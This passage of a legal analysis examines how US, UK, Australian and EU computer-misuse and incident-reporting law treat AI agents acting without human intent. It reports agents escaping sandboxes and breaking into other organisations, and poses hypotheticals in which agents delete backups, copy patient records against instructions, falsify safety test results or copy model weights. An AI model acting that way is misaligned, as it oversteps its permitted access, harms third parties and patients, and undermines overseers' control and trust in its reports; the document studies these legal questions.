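Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. In its petition of August 18, it argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*) and that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). A software trade group supported the petition, complaining that the decision left "profound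 uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the petition evidently failed. The lawsuit continues in the district court, and the Ninth Circuit has so far assessed only Amazon's chances of success on an early record.

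The ruling protects developers much less when an agent does not run in a customer's browser. Ropes & Gray advises that a court may reach a different result if an agent contacts another company's servers directly. The third-party entry is such a case, because the agent runs on the developer's own machines and no customer has asked it to visit the victim. The developer would then be the most natural candidate for the person who "accessed" the system, but the statute still requires that the developer did so intentionally. EFF, the digital rights group whose brief the panel quoted, pointed out that the panel did not have to resolve that problem in the Perplexity case.

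### Whether a developer intended its agent's break-in

No court has decided whether a developer violates the CFAA when its agent breaks into another organization without being asked to. After the July 2026 breaches but before the Perplexity ruling, two groups of lawyers assessed the question differently.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a Mondaq article by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues more confidently that a developer could be liable. Its theory is that disabling a model's safeguards can be reckless, and it cites two cases in which software did harm that its sender had not wanted.

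In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a graduate student who had released a self-copying program in 1988. The program spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers across the country. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car maker's remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's vehicle, and the court allowed the claim to proceed.

These cases are of limited help with the OpenAI incident because both defendants intended the access, though the damage surprised them. Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and Porsche chose to send its update to the customer's car. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a sandbox, so it did not intend them to enter Hugging Face or cause harm there.

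The recklessness standard in section 1030(a)(5)(B) doesn't solve this, because it applies to the damage and not the access. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) doesn't even require recklessness, only that the intentional access caused damage and loss. Both provisions require intentional access, so a prosecutor who couldn't prove it would fail under either.

Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, by lawyers at Alston & Bird, concentrates on intent and separates three situations:

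- **A user tells the agent to hack.** The agent is the user's tool, and the user's intent is enough. Federal law already treats a person who willfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves.
- **A user gives a broad instruction, and the agent breaks in to carry it out.** The advisory suggests that courts may ask whether the break-in was sufficiently foreseeable.
- **The agent breaks in although nobody intended or anticipated it.** The act may be of the kind the CFAA prohibits, but the necessary intent is much harder to prove.

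A court would have to take most care with the second situation, because people foresee many things that they do not intend, and foreseeability alone is closer to the test for negligence. The advisory also mentions willful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps not to learn it. Willful blindness could apply to a company that refuses to read its agents' logs, but it is a substitute for knowledge, and the access offences require intent.

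Previous warnings would strengthen a case. Alston & Bird's lawyers list ignored alerts, disabled controls and excessive permissions as evidence that could matter. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. That makes it easier to call the company careless, but it doesn't show that anyone there wanted or expected its agents to enter another company's systems.

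In Anthropic's incidents, staff asked a model to attack a company they believed was fictional, and the model attacked a real company of the same name. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic intended this kind of access and was wrong only about the target. Anthropic could respond that people who think they are attacking a simulation do not intend to enter anyone else's computer. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, but it would be weaker if staff had noticed that the machines had a live connection and continued anyway.

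On the reported facts, a criminal case against either developer for the break-ins looks weak. A case over a later incident could be stronger, because criminal law generally treats people as intending a result if they know their actions are practically certain to cause it. The July breaches did not make another breach practically certain, but a developer that kept repeating a test after its agents had escaped nearly every time would have trouble arguing that the next escape was unintended.

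A civil claim under the CFAA faces much the same problem of proving intent, because section 1030(g) requires a violation of the Act and also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim who argues only that a developer built or contained its agent badly would therefore do better under state tort law. Alston & Bird's lawyers note that California now generally prevents civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI acted autonomously. A plaintiff suing under the CFAA would still have to prove the intent that the Act requires.

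### What Executive Order 14409 changed

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order mostly concerns cyber defense and government access to advanced models. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

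The section gives two examples: breaching a public or private information system, and "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Both follow from a sentence about a person who "utilizes" AI, which describes using a tool to commit a crime. The section doesn't address an agent that breaks in against its user's wishes, or explain whose intent would count.

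An executive order can set priorities for prosecutors, but it cannot add an offence to a statute or remove the need to prove intent. Section 5 also provides that this order creates no rights that a private party could enforce. Companies testing agents with reduced safeguards were already exposed under the CFAA, though the order may make an investigation or a charge more likely. Ballard Spahr's lawyers therefore went too far when they claimed that these companies may now face exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago".

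### The four test events

The table assumes that no human asked for the harmful act. If someone did, that person's intent would be relevant, and most of the difficulty in the fourth column would disappear.

| Test event | Act | Authority | Intent | Probable result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Damage to backups | Access permitted; permission for the damage disputed | None to cause damage | No offence |
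| Forbidden copy | Copying records outside | Records open to the agent; instruction restricts their use | None; staff prohibited it | No offence |
| Misuse inside the developer | Altering results or copying weights | Altering results not permitted; access to weights depends on the gates | None, unless a person directed it | No offence |
| Third-party entry | Entering another organization's system | None from the system owner | Disputed; probably absent | Offence unlikely, but unsettled |

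In the first three events, the system owner is also the deployer. If the agent is only a tool, whoever uses it is the one acting, and that will often be the hospital or the AI company itself. Neither can sensibly be said to access its own computers without permission. The CFAA could therefore apply only to someone else, such as an employee who secretly gave the agent a harmful instruction, or an outside contractor running it.

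If an employee uses an AI agent to free storage space and it mistakenly deletes backups, "knowingly causes the transmission" might be satisfied, because the employee knew the agent would send deletion commands. The loss of the backups is also damage under the statute. But section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires someone to have intended that damage, and the employee wanted only to free space. The access offences don't help a prosecutor either, because the agent had valid access to the whole system.

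A claim over the forbidden copying fails before intent is considered. The hospital had given the agent access to its patient records, so the agent bypassed no access restriction. Even if a court decided that written policies can restrict access, this instruction limited where the data could go and did not prohibit reading it. Copying also leaves the records intact, so it is unlikely to count as damage. A nurse who deliberately copied the same files could probably rely on these arguments too, though health privacy law might still apply to her.

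**Misuse inside the developer.** Falsifying safety results fits the damage provision much better, because it impairs the integrity of data. Under the reasoning in *Thomas*, no researcher could think that access to a database included permission to falsify it. An employee who deliberately told an agent to change the results could commit an offence even with valid credentials. If no employee did so, the company has still been harmed, but nobody has committed an offence.

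Copying model weights is an access case, so the result depends on whether the developer allowed the agent to reach them. If the agent had ordinary read access, a human who did the same thing for a bad reason would not be liable for unauthorized access under *Van Buren*. If the agent first exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights, its access was unauthorized, and the lack of human intent would be the only obstacle to liability.

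The third-party entry is the easiest case on authorization, because a person who exploited a flaw to enter would be acting without it. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, it is also easier to say that the developer accessed the system than it was to say this of Perplexity. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer intended such an entry or knew that it was practically certain, and an instruction to download software would not be enough to show this.

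### Why "no crime" doesn't mean "no incident"

A hospital's lawyer could reasonably conclude that none of the first three events was an offence, but closing the incident file for that reason would be a mistake.

The CFAA punishes people, whereas FISMA and CIRCIA cover occurrences, which need not be intentional. A hospital with missing backups has to restore them whether an agent misunderstood its task or a thief used the agent's account, and CISA can warn other hospitals in either case.

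Another difference is that the CFAA's definition of damage leaves out confidentiality, while both reporting laws include it. The forbidden copy could therefore be reportable as a serious leak of patient data even though it did no damage in the CFAA's sense.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) and *Thomas* are closer guides to "without lawful authority" than *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court's main decision on authorized computer use. *Van Buren* interpreted "exceeds authorized access", a phrase with its own definition in a criminal statute, while the incident definitions apply "without lawful authority" to the jeopardy. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) and *Thomas* are still imperfect comparisons, because neither incident definition requires intentional damage.

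Courts also have reasons to read criminal laws narrowly, and those reasons carry less weight for a reporting duty. A person convicted under the CFAA can go to prison, so the rule of lenity favors the defendant where the text is truly ambiguous. A hospital that reports an event to CISA isn't admitting to a crime, and under CISA's proposed rule it would have to report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, before it has the proof a jury would need.

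Using criminal law to decide whether an event is a cyber incident is impractical because intent can take too long to establish. If Hugging Face had delayed reporting the attack to law enforcement until it knew whether a human intended it, it would have had to wait for OpenAI to identify its own agents, and even then the question of intent would have been open.

Conduct can also violate the CFAA without being reportable under CIRCIA. An employee who guesses a colleague's password and reads one confidential file on a company server may have committed a CFAA offence. Even if the company is a covered entity under CIRCIA, it would not have to report the intrusion unless the intrusion caused one of the four substantial impacts.

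## Unauthorised acts in United Kingdom and Australian law

British and Australian prosecutors would face the same problem as American ones when an AI agent does damage that no human intended. But both countries' statutes are clearer than the CFAA about authority. Australia also uses almost the same test to define a cyber security incident.

Both countries belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members agree to punish certain acts that people commit intentionally and "without right". The Convention doesn't define that phrase. Under its explanatory report, the meaning depends on context and national law, and authority can come from legislation, a court, a contract or consent. Article 2 applies the phrase to access, while Article 4 applies it to damaging, deleting or altering data, so a person may have a right to access a system but not to damage its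 data. The treaty is more a common standard than the source of either country's wording, since the UK legislated in 1990 and the Australian Parliament's *Cybercrime Act 2001* became law shortly before the treaty opened for signature.

### United Kingdom: consent to each kind of access

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and the intent needn't concern any particular data or computer.

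Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and does not have consent to it from someone who is. Section 17(2) lists the ways of securing access, which include altering or erasing data, copying or moving it elsewhere, using it, and displaying it. A nurse may therefore have consent to display a patient's record but not to copy it to her own storage account. This test suits the forbidden copy much better than the American test in *Van Buren*, which depends on whether the record was open to her.

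Courts applied these rules to insiders in two cases from the 1990s. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers asked operators of the Police National Computer to look up information about some cars for private reasons, although the police allowed the computer to be used only for police work. The Divisional Court held that the officers had not committed the section 1 offence. It reasoned that they had authority to obtain that kind of information, and that Parliament had passed the Act mainly to protect computer systems, not the information on them.

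The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected much of this reasoning in *Ex parte Allison* (1999), an extradition case. Joan Ojomo worked as a credit analyst for American Express in Florida. Her login could open any customer's account, but her employer authorized her to open only the accounts assigned to her. The US government alleged that she had opened other accounts and passed the details to Allison and other people, who used them to forge cards and withdraw cash.

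Allison's side argued that Ojomo had authority over data of that kind, so opening one more account was not unauthorised. Lord Hobhouse, whose opinion the other judges adopted, held that "kind" refers to the kind of access, such as viewing or copying, and not to a group of similar data. Permission to open one customer's account therefore did not allow Ojomo to open another's. Lord Hobhouse still thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right, because the operators had authority to answer police officers' requests and had not exceeded it.

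Under *Allison*, an agent's technical permissions do not settle whether its access is authorised in English law. If a hospital's written instructions tell a billing agent to open only the records of patients with unpaid bills, the agent has no authority to open other records, even if its credentials allow it to. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open whether a written limit like this could affect authorisation under US law.

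The law is less clear when the agent opens permitted records for an improper purpose. The officers in *Bignell* had a private purpose and still won. But Lord Hobhouse described the operators' authority as permission to access data for the purpose of responding to requests, which implies that an owner can limit consent by purpose. A hospital that wants to limit the agent's access in this way has reason to state that limit in writing.

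*Bignell* offers only a weak defence to an employee who asks an AI agent for records she may not see herself. The police officers in that case went through human operators who had their own authority. If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, no second person's authority could cover the request, and a court would look at what the employee herself was entitled to obtain.

### United Kingdom: unauthorized acts

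Section 3, which covers damage, applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about certain effects, such as impairing the computer's operation, hindering access to data or making data unreliable. Under section 17(8), an act is unauthorised if the person has no right to decide whether it may be done and no consent from someone responsible for the computer who has that right.

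Section 3 therefore concerns authority to do the act, as the CFAA's damage provision does. A court may infer the limits of consent, as in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails to disrupt its system. A company with an email address normally consents to receiving email, but the Divisional Court held that this implied consent did not extend to messages sent to interrupt the system. The court was applying an earlier version of section 3, but its reasoning about consent still fits the current one.

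As in *Thomas*, permission to delete some files does not cover every deletion. But under section 3, a person must know that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness is enough only for its effects. A manager who carelessly gives an agent too much access has not committed the offence just because the agent later does something the manager would have forbidden.

### United Kingdom: incidents that need no intruder

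Whether an act was authorised is largely irrelevant under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which apply to operators of essential services such as electricity, water and health care, and to some digital services. Valerie Vaz MP (2026) described them as the UK's only cross-sector cyber regulations. They define an incident as any event with "an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems". Security means a system's ability to resist actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or related services.

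This definition does not require the event to be unauthorised. If an AI agent with full administrator rights corrupts an NHS hospital's appointment system, the hospital can classify the event without examining the agent's instructions.

The threshold is a bigger obstacle. An operator of an essential service must notify its regulator only if the incident significantly affects the continuity of that service, and it must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. A leak of thousands of patient records might not qualify if the hospital kept treating patients normally. The hospital would probably have to report the leak to the Information Commissioner instead, as a privacy matter under data-protection law.

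The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend the 2018 Regulations. Ministers introduced it on November 12, 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's explanatory notes (2025). Comms Council UK (2026), a trade association, said the new definition of an incident would include events capable of affecting network and information systems, even if no data has been compromised. An agent that disabled a hospital's backups could then cause an incident even if no one had yet needed to restore a file. On this description, the test would still be the event's actual or potential effect, so it still wouldn't matter whether the agent's login was valid.

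The Bill as introduced also covers managed service providers, which are companies that run other organizations' IT. A company that sells AI agents to administer its customers' networks could be regulated if its service meets that definition. A developer that only licenses a model is less likely to be regulated.

The Bill had not become law by the end of summer 2026. Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website, reported that the Bill had passed the Commons, completed its second reading in the Lords on July 14 and was due to start committee stage there on September 1. The site expected Royal Assent in late 2026 but no substantive effect until around 2028, because ministers must first make detailed regulations. On that timetable, operators would keep using the 2018 definition until around 2028.

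### Australia: one word in two statutes

The term "unauthorised" is central to both Australia's computer offences and its critical infrastructure rules, with small differences that matter for AI agents.

Under section 476.2 of Australia's Criminal Code, a schedule to the *Criminal Code Act 1995*, access to data, modification of data, or impairment of electronic communications or stored data is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. An act is not unauthorised "merely because he or she has an ulterior purpose for causing it".

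This rule resembles the result in *Van Buren*, but Australia adopted it by statute two decades earlier. If a clerk may open every patient's record and opens a politician's out of curiosity, her curiosity alone does not make the access unauthorized. Because of the word "merely", a prosecutor could still argue that the access was unauthorized for another reason. For example, the hospital might have allowed her to open only the records of patients she is billing. Her purpose would then not matter, because she was not entitled to open that record.

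Two of the offences are particularly relevant:

- **Section 478.1** covers intentional access to, or modification of, "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system such as a password. The person must know that the access or modification is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years.
- **Section 477.2** covers unauthorized modification by a person who knows it is unauthorized and is reckless about whether it will impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The maximum is ten years, and the prosecution needn't show any actual impairment.

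The Code makes it fairly easy to connect a human to an AI agent's act. Under section 476.2(3), a person causes unauthorised access or modification if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". Deploying an agent and giving it credentials could meet that test. But the deployer must also know that the access or modification is unauthorised, which is unlikely if the agent acted against clear instructions.

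### Australia's cyber security incident

The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (the SOCI Act) uses similar language without requiring knowledge or intent. Section 12M defines a cyber security incident as "one or more acts, events or circumstances" involving any of these:

- unauthorized access to, or modification of, computer data or a program;
- unauthorized impairment of electronic communication to or from a computer;
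- unauthorized impairment of the availability, reliability, security or operation of a computer, data or a program.

Section 12N treats access, modification or impairment as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to cause it. This is nearly the same wording as the Criminal Code, but without the rule on ulterior purposes. Subsection (1A) gives the example of an employee or agent of the organization responsible for an asset who exceeds their authority in causing the access or damage. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning of a person who acts for someone else, so it does not cover AI agents.

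The example is still helpful because it confirms that an insider with valid access can cause a cyber security incident. CIRCIA's statutory text has no such example. Without the ulterior-purpose rule, it is also easier to argue that the purpose of the access limits an employee's authority. So the same act by a human could be a cyber security incident without being a crime.

Deciding whose entitlement matters is harder when software does the copying or deleting. Section 12N refers to access "by a person", and the Act's definition of an entity lists individuals, companies, governments and other bodies, but not software. If a hospital that runs an AI agent counts as the person, the agent's acts look authorised, since a hospital is entitled to copy or delete its own files. On that reading, an organisation's own agent could almost never cause it a cyber security incident.

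The alternative is to look at the employee who set the agent to work. If she had no authority to send patient records outside the hospital, a transfer she caused was unauthorised even if she didn't want it. This reading is better because it matches the example in subsection (1A) and allows for incidents that consist of "events" or "circumstances". Its weakness is that it depends on accepting that she caused the transfer, and the SOCI Act has no counterpart to the Criminal Code's rule on substantial contribution. An agent that runs on a schedule may have no obvious employee behind it, although under section 12N(2) it doesn't matter whether anyone can identify the person.

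### Reporting in Australia

The "responsible entity" for a critical infrastructure asset has a reporting duty if ministerial rules or a declaration apply that duty to the asset. A hospital can be such an asset if it has a general intensive care unit. The entity must report within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident with a significant impact on the asset's availability. An impact is generally significant if the incident has materially disrupted essential goods or services.

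Other incidents must be reported within 72 hours if they have had, are having or are likely to have a "relevant impact". The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* explains that reports go to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). A relevant impact is any direct or indirect effect on the asset's availability, integrity or reliability, or on the confidentiality of information about it or stored in it. The effect does not have to be serious. The duty also covers imminent incidents, which CIRCIA excludes.

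A hospital that is unsure whether its agent lacked authority has some reason to report. Failing to make a required report can lead to a civil penalty, and the Act protects the hospital from damages claims over anything it does in good faith to comply with the duty.

The SOCI Act's regime excludes assets outside Australia, apart from certain satellites and submarine cables. It also excludes assets owned by the Commonwealth government or its statutory bodies (other than government business enterprises), unless the minister has declared them critical or the rules prescribe them. A Commonwealth-owned portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, would therefore need a declaration or rule before an AI agent's misuse of it could trigger the Act's reporting duty. The minister makes these declarations privately, so an outsider might not know whether the duty applied.

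### Powers to direct and intervene

Australia's emergency powers used to depend on the definition of a cyber security incident. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* created a regime in Part 3A of the SOCI Act for responding to "serious cyber security incidents". If an AI agent with valid access had brought down a power network, officials might have had to establish that its acts were unauthorised before using these powers.

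The Australian Parliament's 2024 amending Act removed that requirement for most of the powers from December 20, 2024. Part 3A now refers to an "incident", a word the SOCI Act does not define on its own and which can cover a flood or an AI agent's mistake. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the amended part as a government assistance framework for all types of incidents, in line with the Act's "all hazards" approach.

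The minister may use Part 3A if satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no existing regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response. If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, that can replace the requirement of serious prejudice.

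The minister can then authorize three kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it allows | Main extra conditions | Must it be a cyber security incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The department's secretary can require information | The directions are likely to help the response | No |
| Action direction | The secretary can require an organization to do something or stop doing it | The organization is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the direction is necessary, proportionate and feasible | No |
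| Intervention request | ASD can access, modify or analyze the affected computers | An action direction would not be enough; the prime minister and defence minister agree | Yes |

Suppose a hospital network's AI agent is repeatedly shutting down clinical systems through its own administrator account, and managers refuse to turn it off. If the danger is serious enough, the secretary could direct them to revoke the agent's credentials without anyone having to decide whether the agent was authorized. The secretary can also direct other "relevant entities" for an asset, which include companies that manage part of its operation, so a contractor running the agent could receive a direction too.

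If the managers could not carry out the direction and the government wanted ASD to enter the network, it would matter again whether the shutdowns were authorized. HWL Ebsworth, another law firm, notes that the intervention power remains limited to cyber security incidents and is "a mechanism of absolute last resort". The minister would therefore have to be satisfied that the shutdowns were unauthorized within the meaning of section 12N, and would have to decide this when delay would do the most harm.

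This is a weakness, but probably not a fatal one. By then, the hospital would usually have evidence that the agent was exceeding its instructions, and the law requires the minister to be satisfied, not a court to make a finding. The 2021 Act also prevents people from challenging Part 3A decisions under Australia's main judicial review statute, although constitutional review remains available. The hardest case would be an agent following its instructions exactly, because no employee would have exceeded any authority.

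### The test events in both countries

In the forbidden-copy case, the hospital's instructions prohibited the transfer, so on the better view there was no consent to it under UK law and no entitlement to cause it under Australian law. Australia's ulterior-purpose rule doesn't change this, because the destination was forbidden whatever the agent's reason for moving the data there. A nurse who knowingly made the same transfer could face charges in either country, but when the agent makes it against the staff's wishes, no human has the knowledge that the offences require.

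A British hospital could make a good case that the copy was an incident under the 2018 Regulations, but it would not have to notify its regulator if patient care continued. An Australian hospital with an intensive care unit would probably have to report the copy within 72 hours, because the SOCI Act's definition of access includes copying data to another computer, and the copy affects the confidentiality of information stored in the asset. The hospital could avoid this duty only by arguing that the agent's acts were the hospital's own and therefore authorised.

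An employee who falsified an AI company's safety test results would make data unreliable, which is one of the effects listed in section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act and section 477.2 of the Australian Code. Copying model weights between internal servers could also be unauthorised access in Britain, where each kind of access needs consent. If an AI agent does either of these things and no human planned it, there is no offence.

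Neither reporting law is likely to apply. In the UK, training models does not by itself make an AI developer an operator of an essential service. The developer might have duties as a provider of cloud computing, but tampering with its research records would not obviously affect that service. In Australia, the category for data companies covers assets used mainly to provide storage or processing to governments or to other critical infrastructure operators, and research systems would rarely qualify. Many leading developers also keep their research systems abroad. If the agent's misconduct never affected a critical infrastructure asset, Part 3A would not apply either.

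The table covers all four events and assumes that no human asked for the harm.

| Test event | Offence in either country | UK report under the 2018 Regulations | Australian report under the SOCI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | No | Not while patient care continues | Arguable |
| Forbidden copy | No | Not while patient care continues | Probably, within 72 hours |
| Misuse inside the developer | No | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
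| Third-party entry | Unlikely | By the system owner, if covered and its service suffers significantly | By the system owner, if covered and its asset is affected |

The mistaken deletion arguably counts as a cyber security incident in Australia because the SOCI Act has no exclusion for good-faith work like the one in CIRCIA. Deleting data counts as modifying it, and the loss of backups makes the hospital's systems less reliable. The remaining dispute, which also arises under the CFAA, is whether permission for a cleanup covers an honest mistake.

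## NIS2: incidents defined by their effect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, defines an incident by what happens to data or services. If a European hospital's AI agent deletes the wrong files, the hospital therefore doesn't have to work out whether the agent was entitled to delete them. It is harder to determine whether the harm is serious enough to report and whether the directive covers the hospital at all.

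### Whom NIS2 binds

NIS2 is a directive, so member states had to write its requirements into national law by October 17, 2024, and a hospital's duties come from its own country's statute. The directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, digital infrastructure, public administration and research. It generally applies only to medium-sized or larger organizations, but it covers some organizations of any size, such as telecoms providers and a country's only supplier of a service that society depends on.

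Large organizations in the more critical sectors are "essential entities", and most of the other organizations NIS2 covers are "important entities". A large hospital is essential, for example, while a medium-sized one is normally important. Both kinds of entity have the same duty to report incidents. Regulators can randomly check essential entities, but they act against an important one only after receiving an indication that it has broken the rules. NIS2 also lists banks, but they report under a separate law for the financial sector.

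### Three definitions without an intruder

Article 6 of NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that people reach through computer networks and systems. Unlike CIRCIA, which covers only harm "without lawful authority", NIS2 doesn't require the event to be unauthorized. Its definition doesn't mention an attacker or an intention either, so an AI agent can cause an incident even when it uses a valid administrator account.

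Article 21 requires organizations to protect their systems from incidents through an "all-hazards approach". The directive's preamble lists fire, flood, power failure and human error among the hazards, as well as malicious acts. That list would make little sense if only an attack could be an incident.

A near miss is an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, whether or not anyone intervened. The stop command that timed out at OpenAI would be a near miss at a covered organization. Fraunhofer's *Near Miss*, a glossary page, lists a German-language national definition that has the same content and does not mention authorization. Organizations may report near misses but do not have to.

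NIS2 defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. This definition doesn't require an attack either.

Authorization can still matter in deciding whether an event compromised confidentiality. If a hospital tells its agent to send records to an outside laboratory, the transfer compromises nothing, but the same transfer probably compromises confidentiality if the hospital has forbidden it. The hospital's instruction is evidence of who was supposed to have the data. The agent's valid login is much less relevant, since the definition concerns the data and not the access.

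### Malice as something to report

Organizations have to report only significant incidents. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption of the organization's services, financial loss to the organization, or considerable damage to other people or organizations, including non-material damage such as a loss of privacy.

An organization has to consider malice only once it has an incident to report. In its first message, the early warning, it must indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects that "unlawful or malicious acts" caused the incident. A hospital that suspects neither kind of act must still send the warning. The European Union would have no reason to ask about such acts if every reportable incident involved them.

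An AI agent can make even this statement difficult. If the agent copies patient records against instructions, the transfer may be unlawful under data-protection law even if nobody intended harm. In the first hours, the hospital may also suspect that a thief used the agent's account. It can report that suspicion and correct it later, but it should word the report carefully. Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident* warns that a first filing may become the official factual record against which regulators assess everything the organization says afterwards. Since September 11, 2026, a single event can start as many as four reporting deadlines under different EU laws.

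### Digital companies and suspected malice

Malice has more influence on the reporting duty at certain digital companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies when an incident is significant for cloud providers, data centers, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few others. Any one of these is enough:

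- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower;
- the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets;
- a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health;
- "successful, suspectedly malicious and unauthorised access" that could cause severe operational disruption;
- at least two incidents within six months that have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial limit;
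- an effect that exceeds a limit set for the company's type of service.

The first three also cover incidents that could cause such harm but have not yet done so. Only the fourth depends on whether something was authorised, and an incident can qualify under one of the others instead. If a cloud provider's own agent makes a mistake that costs €600,000, the incident is significant even if the agent had permission for everything it did.

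The fourth criterion also covers cases where an intruder has not yet done anything harmful. The Commission's example is an attacker who gets into a network to disrupt services later.

The limits for particular services treat suspected malice more strictly than other causes:

| Type of provider | Complete outage | Limited availability | Data compromised, malice suspected | Data compromised, no malice suspected |
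|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, managed services | More than 30 minutes | More than an hour, for over 5% of EU users or 1 million | Always significant | Over 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Data centers | Any length | More than an hour | Always significant | No specific limit; the general criteria apply |
| Marketplaces, search engines, social networks | Over 5% of EU users or 1 million | Over 5% of EU users or 1 million | Always significant | Over 5% of EU users or 1 million |

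Where the table gives two numbers of users, the smaller one applies. Suppose an agent exposes the data of 3,000 of a cloud provider's 200,000 users in the EU. That is 1.5%, which is below the 5% limit. But if the provider suspects that a thief exposed the data, the incident is significant however many users are affected.

This difference brings back some of the dispute that Article 6 avoids. The regulation doesn't define "malicious". In ordinary use the word implies ill will, so a provider that has traced the exposure to its own agent's error would probably be right to apply the 5% limit. The right choice is less clear if the agent knowingly defied an instruction. Until the provider knows the cause, unexplained copying under a valid account is a good reason to suspect malice.

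The Commission expected some reportable incidents to be mistakes. Under its rules for companies that run the domain name system (the internet's address book), incorrect data caused by misconfiguration is a significant incident unless it affects fewer than 1,000 domain names and no more than 1% of those the company manages.

It also exempts scheduled interruptions and the "planned consequences" of scheduled maintenance. If a cloud provider has an agent take a service offline for a scheduled update, the outage is not a significant incident. If the agent also deletes a customer database, the exemption doesn't cover the deletion, because nobody planned it. The exemption is therefore narrower than CIRCIA's good-faith exclusion, which could cover an honest mistake during a requested task.

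### Deadlines and help

An organization must send the early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment of its severity and impact within 72 hours. It must send a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on at that point, the organization sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

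If an incident involves an AI agent, the regulator would most likely learn about the agent's credentials and instructions from the final report. By then the hospital would have had weeks to establish whether the agent misread its task or somebody manipulated it.

The European Commission considers a digital company aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that one has occurred. The company must also promptly assess any potential incident that an outsider reports to it. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A cloud provider in that position could not ignore the message just because its own monitoring had found nothing.

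Reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to the regulator, which passes them on. The CSIRT or regulator should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must advise on containing the damage if the organization asks. The CSIRT must also provide further technical support on request. If someone suspects a crime, the reply must include guidance on reporting it to the police. The organization can get this help without showing that an agent lacked authority, and reporting does not in itself increase its liability.

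### Orders from regulators

Regulators can demand documents, inspect premises and order a security audit after a significant incident. They can also give an essential entity binding instructions, with a deadline, on the measures "necessary to prevent or remedy an incident". A regulator could use this power to make a large hospital revoke an agent's credentials while the agent was still deleting files. Regulators normally must share their preliminary findings and allow time for a response, but can skip this step if it would delay immediate action.

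The equivalent list for important entities includes binding instructions to remedy deficiencies or infringements, but doesn't mention preventing or remedying an incident. A regulator might therefore have to identify a weakness in a medium-sized hospital's security before giving it the same order. That shouldn't be difficult if an agent has destroyed the backups, because Article 21 requires both access control policies and backup management.

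Entities can be fined under NIS2 for failing to manage security risks or report incidents, but having an incident is not in itself a breach. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. If an essential entity ignores certain orders, regulators can suspend a certification or authorization, or ask a court or other competent body to temporarily bar the chief executive from managing the entity. Neither measure applies to public administration bodies.

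NIS2 doesn't give officials the power to enter a company's network and change it themselves, which ASD can do in Australia as a last resort. A member state that wants this power has to rely on national law.

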